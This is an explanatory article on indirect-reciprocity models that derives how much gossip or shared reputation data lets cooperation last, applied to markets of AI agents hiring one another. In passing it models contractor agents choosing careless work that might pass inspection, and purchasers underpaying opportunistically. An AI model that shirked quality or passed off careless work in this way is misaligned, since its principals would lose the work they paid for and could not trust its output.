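# How much shared reputation information AI agents need before gossip stabilises cooperation

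## Why cooperation among strangers depends on agreement about reputations

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, unlike direct reciprocity, where the same two partners exchange favours (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026). The recipient need never return the help, because third parties who learn of it reward the helper later. Evolutionary theorists use indirect reciprocity to explain why people in large groups help others whom they may never meet again. The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that hire and pay one another on behalf of users and often deal with strangers. *Anduin* (2026) counted 66 million payments in 157 days on x402, the largest such marketplace.

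Third parties can reward help only if they know about it. Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents that never meet the same partner twice will always refuse to help if only the two agents involved see what happened. Information therefore has to spread, through observation or through gossip, which here means passing on a rating of a third party. Those who receive the information also have to reach similar judgements. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) uses a simple game and a few rules for judging how others play it to derive a formula for the least gossip that produces enough agreement to stabilise cooperation.

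### The donation game and the norms for judging it

In the donation game, a donor can help a recipient, at a cost c to itself and a larger benefit b to the recipient, or refuse, which leaves both unaffected. Suppose c is 1 and b is 5, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 5. An agent that acts once as donor and once as recipient nets 4 if everybody helps, 0 if nobody does, and 5 if it alone refuses. Each refusal saves the donor 1 and deprives the recipient of 5, and the recipient will probably never get a chance to retaliate.

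In the model, some agents always help, some never help, and others are discriminators. Discriminators help recipients they regard as good and refuse those they regard as bad. A donor that means to help may fail to do so, and an observer may misjudge what it sees. Kawakatsu and colleagues set both error rates at 2 per cent in their main examples.

Discriminators need a way to arrive at ratings. A social norm is the rule by which an observer turns a donor's action into a good or bad rating. The simplest norm, image scoring, looks at the action alone: help earns a good rating and refusal a bad one. A discriminator that refuses a notorious free-rider then loses its own good name. Image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once donors sometimes fail to deliver help they intended, as *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts from the earlier theory. Later models therefore let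 the verdict depend on the recipient's rating too. Three such norms recur in the literature:

| What the donor does | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | bad | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | good | good | bad |

The norms differ only over bad recipients. Under Stern Judging, a donor is rated good only if it refuses to help them. Under Simple Standing, it is rated good whether it helps or refuses, and under Shunning it is rated bad either way. In every row, "good" and "bad" are the observer's ratings of the recipient. The donor acted on its own rating, which may differ.

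### Who thinks what of whom

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, represent the ratings in a population as an image matrix, where each cell holds the rating that the row's agent gives the column's agent. Under public assessment, all the entries in a column are the same, so the matrix reduces to a list with one rating per agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as a central authority that rates each donor, with the whole population adopting its rating. Under private assessment, each agent fills in its own row, so the entries in a column can differ. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) gives three reasons for these differences: only some agents see a given interaction, individual observers make mistakes, and agents may apply different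 norms.

A population of four shows what happens next. Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana are all discriminators who follow Stern Judging. Bob once tried to help somebody and failed because of a fault. Alice and Dana saw that interaction and rate Bob bad. Charlie saw a different one, in which Bob did help, and rates him good. All other ratings are good. Three games follow, and only bystanders revise their ratings after each one, as in the simulations in *We both think you did wrong* (Krellner and Han, 2023).

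1. Alice meets Bob, whom she rates bad, and refuses him. Charlie, who rates Bob good, sees a refusal of a good recipient and marks Alice down. Dana, who shares Alice's view of Bob, still rates Alice good.
2. Charlie meets Alice and refuses her. Bob and Dana both rate Alice good, so both mark Charlie down.
3. Dana meets Charlie and refuses him. Alice still rates Charlie good and marks Dana down. Bob thinks Charlie deserved the refusal, and his rating of Dana stays good.

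The image matrix now looks like this:

| Judge | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | – | bad | good | bad |
| **Bob** | good | – | bad | good |
| **Charlie** | bad | good | – | good |
| **Dana** | good | bad | bad | – |

At the start, ten of the twelve ratings were good and only Bob's column was split. Now six are good and every column is split, even though Bob's failed delivery was the only error and all four have applied the norm correctly since. Each game rewrites only the donor's column, and the new ratings depend on how the donor and each observer rate the recipient, as *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) explains. A split in the recipient's column can therefore pass into the donor's. Krellner and Han note that a single disagreement can spread through an entire population without further error,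 until all opinions are bad or close to random.

Simple Standing would have produced the same matrix, since it judges refusals exactly as Stern Judging does. But it removes a different source of disagreement. If Charlie had met Bob and helped him, Alice and Dana would have marked Charlie down for helping a bad recipient under Stern Judging, but not under Simple Standing. Under Shunning, Charlie and Dana would have agreed about Alice after the first game, but only because both would have rated her bad, even though Dana would have made the same refusal herself.

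In larger populations, agreement about reputations can fall to the level of chance. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that with Stern Judging, private assessment and no gossip, a population of discriminators settles at an average reputation (r) of 1/2, where r is the chance that a randomly chosen agent regards another as good. Two agents then agree about a third agent only half the time. Private assessment also undermines other norms. Earlier theory had identified eight norms, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable under public assessment, including Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the eight are no longer stable once agents judge privately and sometimes misperceive what they see.

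Agreement and average reputation are separate quantities, although both fall in this case. Krellner and Han give the example of a population with an average reputation of 0.6. If opinions are independent, two agents agree about a third with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. If instead everyone likes the same 60 per cent of the population and dislikes the rest, the average is still 0.6 but everyone agrees. They also show that when many agents watch the same act, some norms, such as those that approve of help regardless of who receives it, produce high agreement without gossip or any other communication.

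### What it means to stabilise cooperation

In these models, agents tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more, but slowly enough for ratings to settle between changes. A population of discriminators is stable if a few agents with another strategy cannot invade it, meaning that they earn less than the discriminators around them and so are not copied.

Agreement decides whether that condition holds. Among discriminators, an agent receives help in proportion to its own average reputation. What it pays depends on its strategy: an agent that always helps pays every time, a discriminator pays only for recipients it rates good, and an agent that never helps pays nothing. With b = 5, c = 1, Stern Judging and error rates of 2 per cent, the payoff equations of Kawakatsu and colleagues give the following average earnings for one turn as donor and one as recipient, in a population made up almost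 entirely of discriminators:

| Strategy | Private assessment, no gossip | Public assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminates | 1.96 | 3.77 |
| Always helps | 1.47 | 3.55 |
| Never helps | 2.45 | 0.28 |

In the private column, every strategy has the same average reputation, 1/2. An agent that never helps is as likely to be in good standing as one that always follows the norm, so it receives the same help without giving any, and refusers spread. In the public column, the average reputation is about 0.06 for refusers and 0.96 for discriminators, so refusing is no longer an advantage. Unconditional helpers also do slightly worse than discriminators, because they keep helping the few agents in bad standing, which means they give more help and lose some reputation for it. Gossip moves a population from the private column towards the public one, and the formula for the minimum gives the point at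 which discriminators begin to do better.

Universal refusal is also stable, with or without gossip. A lone discriminator among refusers receives nothing. Under Stern Judging it still rates about half of them good, because refusing a bad recipient earns approval, and with the figures above it loses 0.49 per turn as donor by helping them. Kawakatsu and colleagues simulated 100 agents with b/c at 5 and found that, with enough gossip, the starting mix of strategies determined whether the population ended up with discriminators or refusers. Without gossip, all six of their runs ended in universal refusal. Zhu and colleagues similarly find that refusing everybody remains an equilibrium among rational players even when all of them can hear the gossip. The claim that gossip stabilises cooperation therefore means that cooperation can last once it is common, and leaves open how it becomes common.

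### A market of purchasing agents

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market with counterparts to most of these parts. Twenty-five language-model agents each post tasks on behalf of a principal and bid on other agents' tasks. The agent that posts a task picks a contractor on price, proposal and track record, inspects the finished work, and pays between half and all of the agreed price. The contractor bears the computing cost of the work. The market adds each outcome to the agents' histories. Every six rounds it also removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, which is a mechanical version of the imitation in the theory.

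The donor in this market is the contractor when it chooses between careful work and less careful work that might pass. The cost c is the extra computation that careful work takes. The recipient is the purchasing agent, and the benefit b is the value of the extra quality to that agent. The observers are the agents that rate the contractor, including the purchaser that hired it and any others that can see the work or its record. A discriminating contractor would work carefully for purchasers in good standing and less carefully for the rest. Since every agent both buys and sells, a contractor that works carefully today can expect other agents to do the same for it later.

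A benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 is conceivable here. Liu and colleagues set the reward for a task at five times what a reference model spends on solving it, and higher for tasks that often fail. But they chose that figure, and it covers whole tasks; the ratio for the last bit of extra care could be much lower. The purchaser's payment of the withheld half of the price is a transfer, not a second donation game. One side receives exactly what the other gives up, so b equals c and the payment itself brings the pair no net gain.

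The conditions for private disagreement are also present. For work of middling to poor quality, the correlation between quality and payment in *Diagon* was only 0.16, and purchasers underpaid 14 per cent of the work that was objectively adequate. Some of the underpayment may be opportunism, but if even half of it is misjudgement, the error rate is 7 per cent, more than three times the 2 per cent in the examples above. Two purchasers who receive similar work from one contractor could then easily give that contractor opposite ratings.

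The analogy is weakest in how agents are paired. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, point out that models of indirect reciprocity usually don't let agents choose their partners, and assume that records of past conduct are shared and honest. Agents in *Diagon* do choose their partners, and purchasers hired agents that had also hired them far more often than the roughly 8 per cent expected from random trading. Part of the cooperation in that market may therefore be direct reciprocity, which doesn't need gossip.

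## Mathematical analysis: the minimum amount of gossip

When agents observe one another independently, they keep forming new disagreements about reputations, and gossip removes some of these disagreements. Kawakatsu and colleagues calculate how much gossip discriminators need to earn more than agents that never help. They first work out how much disagreement remains after a given amount of gossip. They use that to calculate the average reputation of discriminators, and then use the reputations to calculate what each strategy earns.

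### The cycle of observation, gossip and imitation

The model runs in cycles of three steps:

1. Every agent plays the donation game with every other agent, once as donor and once as recipient.
2. Every agent re-rates every other agent. To rate Alice, Bob picks one of her recipients at random, looks at what she did, and applies the social norm, using his own current rating of that recipient. The verdict replaces his earlier rating of her.
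3. The agents gossip about one another for a fixed number of rounds.

Two observers of Alice will usually pick different recipients and so judge her on different acts, and each may independently make mistakes. Step 2 therefore creates new disagreement in every cycle, even if the last period of gossip ended in full agreement. This step also erases whatever Bob had heard about Alice. Gossip still affects how he rates her, because either his or Alice's opinion of her recipient may come from gossip.

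The cycle repeats until average reputations stop changing, and agents imitate those who earn more only after that. Models in this field usually treat ratings as changing faster than strategies, so that earnings can be calculated from settled ratings. This works only if ratings settle at a level that doesn't depend on where they started. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, prove that they do for five standard norms, under both private and public assessment. They note that earlier work had assumed this without confirming it.

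This assumption is less safe for AI agents than for people, because an operator can change the strategy of thousands of agents at once with one software update. Until the ratings catch up, the agents' earnings will reflect their old conduct, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

### Why random copying multiplies disagreement by e^(−τ)

In each round of gossip, and separately for each agent under discussion, every agent picks a random member of the population and adopts that member's rating. Take Alice's and Bob's ratings of Charlie in a population of N agents. With probability 1/N, Alice and Bob pick the same member and then agree for certain. Otherwise they take over the ratings of two different members, who were as likely to disagree as Alice and Bob were. One round therefore multiplies the chance of disagreement by 1 − 1/N, and T rounds multiply it by

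(1 − 1/N)^T ≈ e^(−T/N) = e^(−τ)

where τ = T/N is the gossip duration. With 100 agents and 40 rounds, τ is 0.4. The exact factor is 0.669 and the approximation gives 0.670, so about a third of the disagreements disappear. Population geneticists use the same calculation for the loss of variety when each generation inherits its genes at random from the one before. In the gossip model, the two variants of the gene are the opinions "Charlie is good" and "Charlie is bad".

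When two agents disagree about Charlie and one copies the other, they are equally likely to end up agreeing that he is good or that he is bad. So if 60 per cent of agents rate him good before the gossip, the expected share afterwards is still 60 per cent, although the actual share drifts towards 0 or 100 per cent. This kind of gossip makes opinions more alike without making them more accurate, so a population can converge on a wrong opinion.

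The number of rounds needed for a given τ grows with the population, because two agents are less likely to pick the same member when the population is larger. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that no finite number of rounds would increase agreement in an infinite population, where two agents would never pick the same member.

τ counts the rounds of gossip between two rounds of direct observation, so agents that start observing one another twice as often must also gossip twice as often to keep τ the same. The extra observations don't give them better information, because in the model each new observation replaces the old rating instead of adding to it. Agents that kept a running average would probably disagree less and need less gossip.

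### Why a single source can do the same work

Agents could all consult the same source instead of asking random peers. In this version of the model, one randomly chosen agent serves as the source during each period of gossip. For each agent under discussion, every other agent adopts the source's rating with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own.

Alice and Bob both consult the source about Charlie with probability Q², and then they agree. If only one of them does, nothing is gained. The source formed its rating from a single observation, like everybody else, so it is as likely to disagree with Bob as Alice was. Consultation therefore multiplies disagreement by 1 − Q². The two kinds of gossip have the same effect when e^(−τ) = 1 − Q², or

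τ = −log(1 − Q²)

with the natural logarithm. A τ of 0.01 corresponds to a Q of about 0.10, and a τ of 1 to a Q of about 0.80. Because Q enters as a square, occasional consultation achieves little: if agents consult the source half the time, only a quarter of the disagreements disappear.

The arrangements are equivalent only in the agreement they produce. They may differ in the resources they require and in what happens if the source is dishonest. The source in the model has no special knowledge and only makes opinions uniform, so a registry that saw many transactions could do better.

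Kawakatsu and colleagues show that a third arrangement has the same effect. An observer can judge a donor by the donor's own rating of the recipient instead of the observer's, which earlier work calls empathetic assessment. If observers do this with probability Q², reputations are exactly the same as with a single source. This method takes fewer consultations because one agent can adopt another's rating on its own, whereas a shared source helps only if both have used it. Among AI agents, however, it would depend on donors reporting their ratings honestly. An agent that never helps could claim to have rated every recipient bad.

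### The average reputation of discriminators

The next step is to find r, the average reputation, in a population of only discriminators who follow Stern Judging. Let u_a be the chance that an observer misjudges what it sees, and u_e the chance that a donor who means to help fails to.

A discriminator's new rating depends on how the donor and the observer each rate the recipient. Without gossip, the chance that the donor rates the recipient good and the observer rates it bad is r(1 − r), and the reverse case is equally likely. Gossip multiplies both by e^(−τ). Writing D for the result, r(1 − r)e^(−τ), there are four cases:

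| Donor's view of recipient | Observer's view | Probability | Donor intends to | Chance that donor earns a good rating | With 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | r − D | help | (1 − u_e)(1 − u_a) + u_e u_a | 0.961 |
| good | bad | D | help | (1 − u_e)u_a + u_e(1 − u_a) | 0.039 |
| bad | good | D | refuse | u_a | 0.020 |
| bad | bad | 1 − r − D | refuse | 1 − u_a | 0.980 |

In the top row, the donor earns a good rating if it delivers the help and the observer judges correctly, or if it fails to deliver the help and the observer misjudges. In the two middle rows, the donor has followed the norm by its own judgement and almost always earns a bad rating. Taylor Kessinger, one of the model's authors, describes the third row in *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024), a University of Pennsylvania account of the work. Kessinger says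 that anyone who punishes a bad actor needs others to agree about the wrongdoing, because "otherwise, they might see you as the bad actor".

Ratings have settled when the chance of earning a good rating equals the average reputation. Multiplying each probability by the matching chance and adding up gives

r = (ε)r + (1 − u_a)(1 − r) − 2K r(1 − r)e^(−τ)

where ε is the entry for the top row and K = (1 − 2u_a)(1 − u_e). The first two terms give the reputation that discriminators would have if everybody agreed. The last term is what they lose through disagreement. K is the difference that an intention makes: when the observer rates the recipient good, a donor that means to help is more likely to earn a good rating than one that refuses, by exactly K. With both error rates at 2 per cent, K is 0.941 and the equation becomes

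r = 0.961r + 0.98(1 − r) − 1.88r(1 − r)e^(−τ)

Without gossip, e^(−τ) is 1 and the solution is r = 1/2. With unlimited gossip, the last term vanishes and r is 0.96. For any τ in between, the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, because it is quadratic and its right-hand side is larger than r when r is 0 and smaller when r is 1. A population of discriminators therefore reaches the same average reputation from any starting point. The same equation shows that a small deviation shrinks by 63 per cent within three cycles, however much the agents gossip. But each cycle requires every agent to re-rate every other, which could take a very long time in a large market.

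### When helping pays for itself

The only difference between a discriminator and an agent that never helps is that the discriminator helps recipients it rates good. Which of them does better depends on whether helping these recipients improves the discriminator's reputation enough to make up for what it gives up.

If the observer also rates the recipient good, the attempt to help raises the donor's chance of a good rating by K. If the observer rates the recipient bad, the same attempt lowers the chance by K, since Stern Judging condemns help for the bad. Given that the donor rates the recipient good, an observer disagrees with probability (1 − r)e^(−τ). (One minus this probability is the conditional agreement, h_G, which also allows a comparison with other ways of reaching agreement.) On average, then, helping improves the donor's chance of a good rating by

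K[1 − 2(1 − r)e^(−τ)]

In a population of discriminators, a good rating brings help worth b. Failed deliveries reduce the cost of helping and the help received by the same factor, so they cancel out here. Helping pays if b times the improvement exceeds c. Dividing by c and K gives the condition for resisting agents that never help:

(b/c)[1 − 2(1 − r)e^(−τ)] > (b/c)* = 1/[(1 − 2u_a)(1 − u_e)]

Without gossip, r is 1/2 and the square bracket is zero. Helping a recipient in good standing then does nothing for the donor's reputation, because the observer is as likely to condemn it as to approve. Agents that never help therefore always win, however large the benefit. With complete agreement, the bracket is 1 and the condition reduces to b/c > (b/c)*, where (b/c)* is the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio already known from models of public assessment. With errors of 2 per cent, it is 1.063.

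Discriminators also have to resist agents that always help. But once there is some gossip, observers share a donor's low opinion of a recipient more often than not, so helping that recipient brings no net benefit. Under Stern Judging, the minimum amount of gossip therefore depends only on what discriminators need to resist agents that never help.

### The formula for the critical gossip duration

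At the critical duration τ* the two sides of the condition are equal. Substituting this equality into the equation for r removes the exponential and leaves

r = (1 − u_a)/[2(1 − u_a) − c/b]

which is the average reputation at the threshold. Putting it back into the condition gives the formula that Kawakatsu and colleagues report. With x for b/c and m for the minimum ratio under complete agreement, it reads

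τ* = log{[2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − u_a)))] · [x/(x − m)]}

Take b/c = 5 and both error rates at 2 per cent:

- 1/(2 × 0.98) is 0.510, and 5/(5 − 0.510) is 1.114, so the first factor is 2 − 1.114 = 0.886.
- m is 1.063, so the second factor is 5/(5 − 1.063) = 1.270.
- The product is 1.126, and its natural logarithm is 0.118.

The corresponding probability of consulting a single source is Q = √(1 − e^(−0.118)), or about 0.33. In a population of 100, peers would need 12 rounds of gossip between two rounds of observation. This much gossip removes about 11 per cent of the disagreements.

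The minimum depends heavily on the benefit-to-cost ratio. The following values, calculated from the paper's equations, assume errors of 2 per cent:

| b/c | τ* | Equivalent Q | Disagreements removed | Average reputation at τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 75% | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 40% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 29% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 11% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 6% | 0.53 |

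As b/c falls towards 1.063, τ* grows without bound, because even complete agreement would then barely make helping worthwhile. When b/c is large, τ* is roughly 0.55 divided by b/c, and it approaches zero without reaching it as b/c grows. A valuable service that costs little to provide therefore needs very little gossip, while a market in which careful work is worth only slightly more than it costs needs near-consensus.

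Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that more frequent errors of either kind raise the minimum, by an amount that depends on b/c. Suppose that purchasing agents misjudge 7 per cent of what they see, as the underpayment in the *Diagon* market might suggest. At b/c = 5, τ* rises only from 0.12 to 0.14, but at b/c = 1.5 it rises from 0.51 to 0.75. At b/c = 1.1, no amount of gossip is enough, because the minimum b/c has risen to 1.19 even when all agents agree. Errors in passing ratings on are a separate problem from these errors in acting and observing.

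Murase and Hilbe derive the same threshold from a more general model, in a version where donors never fail to deliver the help they intend. The original analysis tests discriminators against only two rivals, agents that always help and agents that never do. Murase and Hilbe show that above the threshold, discriminators resist an invader with any rule for deciding whom to help, including rules that involve chance, provided the invader judges others by the same norm as the discriminators. An agent that acts in the same way as discriminators but judges others differently could perhaps invade, particularly if its norm produces more agreement.

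### Stability is not the same as a high level of cooperation

In a population of discriminators, the average reputation equals the share of encounters in which the donor intends to help. This share depends on τ and the error rates, but not on b/c. A higher b/c makes it easier to keep out agents that never help, but it doesn't make discriminators intend to help more often. At b/c = 10, a population can be stable even though its members intend to help in only 53 per cent of encounters.

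The table below shows the effect of increasing gossip when b = 5, c = 1 and errors are 2 per cent. All figures are calculated from the paper's equations. Earnings are for one turn as donor and one as recipient, in a population almost entirely of discriminators. The last column gives the share of discriminators above which they become more common in a population that contains only discriminators and agents that never help.

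| τ | Average reputation (r) | Discriminator earns | Agent that never helps earns | Share of discriminators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.45 | never enough |
| 0.118 (τ*) | 0.56 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 2.76 | 1.49 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.53 | 0.56 | 30% |
| unlimited | 0.96 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 21% |

At the threshold, where the two strategies by definition earn the same, donors intend to help in only 56 per cent of encounters, compared with 50 per cent without gossip. To reach 90 per cent, the agents need a τ of about 1, more than eight times the minimum. Consulting a single source would have to become correspondingly more common, with Q rising from 0.33 to 0.80. Unlimited gossip adds only another 6 percentage points. An operator who wants a productive market, not just a stable one, should therefore aim well above τ*.

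The last column shows another reason to have more gossip than the minimum. The threshold guarantees only that discriminators can resist a few agents that never help. At τ = 0.15, slightly above the minimum, such agents take over once they make up about 12 per cent of the population. At τ = 0.4 they need a slight majority, and at τ = 1 about 70 per cent. More gossip thus lets cooperation survive larger disturbances and makes it easier to establish, although a substantial minority of discriminators must be present from the beginning even when everybody agrees about reputations.

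Kawakatsu and colleagues simulated 100 agents, again with b/c at 5. The agents started with random opinions, and their ratings had 100 cycles to settle before any imitation began. After that, one randomly chosen agent per cycle compared its earnings with another's, and was more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other had out-earned it. Each run continued until every agent used the same strategy. At τ = 0.4, the boundary between starting mixes that led to discriminators and those that led to refusers was roughly the one calculated from the equations.

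The simulations support the use of smooth equations for a population as small as 100. But a τ of 0.4 is more than three times the predicted minimum, so these runs test whether gossip can stabilise cooperation at all and provide little evidence that the exact threshold is 0.118. In a finite population, chance matters more near the threshold, where discriminators have only a slight advantage and a random increase in the number of refusers could reverse that advantage.

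### Simple Standing and Shunning

Other norms lead to different minimums. Using the general formula of Kawakatsu and colleagues, which considers only agents that never help as invaders, b/c = 5 and errors of 2 per cent give:

| Norm | Gossip needed to resist agents that never help | Average reputation at that point | Average reputation under complete agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | none | 0.83 | 0.96 |
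| Stern Judging | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Shunning | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.34 |

Image scoring is absent from the table because gossip makes no difference to it. Observers who apply image scoring ignore the recipient's rating, so disagreement about recipients doesn't affect their judgements.

Shunning is the clearest case of stability without cooperation. It rates every donor that meets a bad recipient as bad, so bad ratings spread. At the threshold, discriminators regard only one agent in forty as good and help almost nobody. They can keep out agents that never help, but they behave almost the same as those agents. Even when agents agree completely about reputations, donors intend to help in only about a third of encounters.

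Simple Standing needs less gossip because helping never counts as bad under this norm, so disagreement hurts a donor only when the observer considers a refusal unjustified. Without gossip, discriminators have an average reputation of 0.83 and agents that never help have 0.18. Gossip is necessary against such agents only if b/c is below about 1.28.

Agents that always help are a greater threat under this norm. Helping bad agents does not harm their reputation, and they avoid the unjustified refusals that damage discriminators' reputations. At b/c = 5 they earn more than the discriminators around them until τ reaches about 1.5, more than ten times the minimum under Stern Judging. This need not end cooperation, since unconditional helpers also cooperate. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that the two types can settle into a stable mixture, with enough discriminators to keep out agents that never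 help. They therefore treat resistance to those agents as the relevant test under Simple Standing. But Murase and Hilbe caution that, when agents form their opinions independently, nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive a wider range of strategies, such as helping at random.

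## Mathematical analysis: the agreement that any mechanism must reach

Gossip stabilises cooperation by making agents agree, but agents can also come to agree in other ways. Murase and Hilbe work out how much agreement discriminators need, however it arises. Besides the norm, the error rates and b/c, their conditions depend on only two properties of the ratings, the average reputation, r, and the conditional agreement, h_G. The conditional agreement is the chance that a second agent regards someone as good, given that a first agent does. This chance equals r if opinions are independent and 1 under public assessment.

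The four agents in the earlier example show how to read h_G off an image matrix. At the start, ten ratings were good. Both of the other judges shared nine of them, and neither shared the tenth, Charlie's good opinion of Bob. So h_G was 0.9. After three games, six ratings were good, and the chance that another judge shared one of them had dropped to a third. The average reputation fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.5. (With so few agents, h_G can end up below r by chance.)

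The same two numbers, r and h_G, also determine how often agents disagree about those in bad standing. Let h_B be the chance that a second agent regards someone as good when the first regards them as bad. Every disagreement consists of one good opinion and one bad one, so r(1 − h_G) = (1 − r)h_B.

### Why cooperation fails when opinions are independent

Suppose that Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. For her to act as a discriminator out of self-interest, helping must leave her better off when she rates Bob good and worse off when she rates him bad. Her gain depends on Charlie's opinion of Bob, because Charlie uses it to judge her. If opinions are independent, Alice's rating of Bob contains no information about Charlie's. Helping then changes her expected payoff by the same amount whether she rates Bob good or bad, so it cannot leave her better off in one case and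 worse off in the other.

Murase and Hilbe turn this into a proof that covers invaders with any strategy, however complex:

1. When opinions are independent, an invader's choice of whom to help looks random to observers. Only the share of encounters in which it helps, p, affects its reputation.
2. Its chance of a good rating is a straight-line function of p, and so is the help that it receives.
3. Its payoff is therefore (bv − c)p plus a constant, where v is the extra help that it receives for each act of help it gives.

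An agent's payoff is linear in how often it helps, so the agent does best by always helping if bv exceeds c and by never helping if bv is below c. A discriminator, which helps some recipients and refuses others, never earns more than both an agent that always helps and one that never does. Evolutionary stability requires every rare invader to earn strictly less than the residents, so no norm that makes help conditional on reputation can be evolutionarily stable.

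Which invader succeeds depends on the norm. Under Stern Judging with independent opinions, v is zero and agents that never help can invade. Under Simple Standing with 2 per cent errors, v is about 0.78. At b/c = 5, this makes bv almost four times the cost, and agents that always help can invade.

The exception is a norm for which bv equals c exactly. Generous Scoring achieves this by ignoring the recipient and forgiving a fixed share of refusals, which is 79 per cent when b/c = 5 and assessment errors are 2 per cent. Every strategy then earns the same, so refusers gain no advantage, but nothing keeps them out. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes a wider class of norms with this property. A designer could hardly rely on these norms, because the right amount of forgiveness depends on the exact value of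 b/c.

Even a norm that keeps out refusers can let in agents that help at random. In simulations of 100 agents, Murase and Hilbe had random helpers help 87.5 per cent of the time, as often as discriminators do under Simple Standing. When agents formed opinions independently, the two types earned the same whatever the mix, so random helpers could spread by chance. When all agents watched the same acts, discriminators earned more.

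### The threshold for Stern Judging

Once opinions are correlated, Alice's rating of Bob helps her predict Charlie's. Under Stern Judging, the earlier condition for resisting agents that never help can then be written as

h_G > ½[1 + (b/c)*/(b/c)]

Here (b/c)* is again the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio under complete agreement, which is 1.063 with errors of 2 per cent. At b/c = 5, h_G must exceed 0.61.

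Gossip is one way to get there. From the derivation of τ*, the chance that an observer doesn't share a donor's good opinion is

1 − h_G = (1 − r)e^(−τ)

The critical gossip duration is therefore the amount of gossip that raises h_G to its threshold.

Glynatsi and colleagues give exact conditions for stability at any error rate, assuming public assessment. Stern Judging and Simple Standing have the same minimum ratio, (b/c)*. The formula includes a third kind of error, mistaking a refusal for help. In a market of purchasing agents, an inspection that passes careless work makes this error. If observers mistake a fifth of refusals for help, (b/c)* rises from 1.063 to 1.33. The last column of the table applies this figure to private assessment.

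| b/c | h_G needed | h_G needed if a fifth of refusals pass as help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.98 | impossible |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

If opinions were independent, h_G would equal the average reputation, which is 0.56 at the threshold for b/c = 5. The required h_G is only 5 percentage points higher, so a fairly weak correlation between opinions is enough. When help is worth little more than it costs, poor inspection raises the required agreement considerably: at b/c = 1.5, agents need 94 per cent conditional agreement instead of 85.

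### Measuring agreement in a working market

To calculate τ, a designer would need to know how often agents gossip between observations, and whether they pick partners at random and adopt what they hear. Real agents may weigh or ignore what others tell them. The designer can avoid these questions by measuring h_G from the agents' ratings. For each agent, g is the share of other agents that rate it good. The average of g is r, and in a large population h_G is the average of g² divided by r.

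The designer can estimate h_G from a sample by picking good ratings at random and, for each one, asking a second agent for its opinion of the same party. About 2,300 such pairs, each concerning a different party, estimate h_G to within 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and the number needed doesn't grow with the population. The estimate includes agreement from every source, such as shared records or a common underlying model. One difficulty is that the theory assumes everybody rates everybody, but most agents in a large market have no opinion of most others.

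High agreement is also no use if ratings don't depend on conduct. In a market where nearly everybody has a top rating, h_G is close to 1, but an agent loses nothing by doing careless work. A designer should therefore check that r and h_G fit together. Under Stern Judging with errors of 2 per cent, they should satisfy

r = 0.98/[1.02 + 1.88(1 − h_G)]

which means that r cannot exceed 0.96. A market with an average reputation of 0.99 is either applying another norm or making different errors. Agents that intend to help in 90 per cent of encounters need an h_G of about 0.96, well above the 0.61 that makes them stable at b/c = 5.

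### When everybody sees the same events

An operator might try to create agreement by publishing a log of all transactions and letting agents draw their own conclusions. Murase and Hilbe analyse a comparable case, in which every agent observes every act but judges it privately, with an assessment error rate of 2 per cent.

Under Stern Judging, this does not increase agreement. Two observers reach the same verdict on the donor if they agree about the recipient, and opposite verdicts if they disagree, unless exactly one of them makes a mistake. Disagreement about recipients therefore carries over in full to donors. In about 4 per cent of cases exactly one of the two observers errs, which turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. These two effects balance only when half of all pairs disagree. Both r and h_G settle at 0.5, and the norm fails at any b/c.

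Simple Standing does much better, with an r of about 0.96 and an h_G of about 0.98. But it is stable only if b/c is roughly between 1 and 2. Agents that never help can invade below that range, and agents that always help can invade above it.

The upper limit exists because agents agree far less about bad recipients than about good ones. About half of bad ratings are mistakes by a single observer. The other half concern donors that refused a good recipient by mistake and lost their standing with nearly everybody. So when Alice rates Bob bad, Charlie rates him good about half the time, and h_B is 0.5. If Alice refuses Bob, she runs a large risk of being rated bad. Under Simple Standing, she can avoid that risk by helping him, which is worth the cost once b/c exceeds about 2.

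Murase and Hilbe also try norms between the two, which approve of helping a bad recipient only some of the time. When a norm approves in half of these cases, the average reputation is still about 0.9 and the stable range of b/c is wide. They find that the range narrows as agents see fewer of the same acts, and disappears when each act has only one observer.

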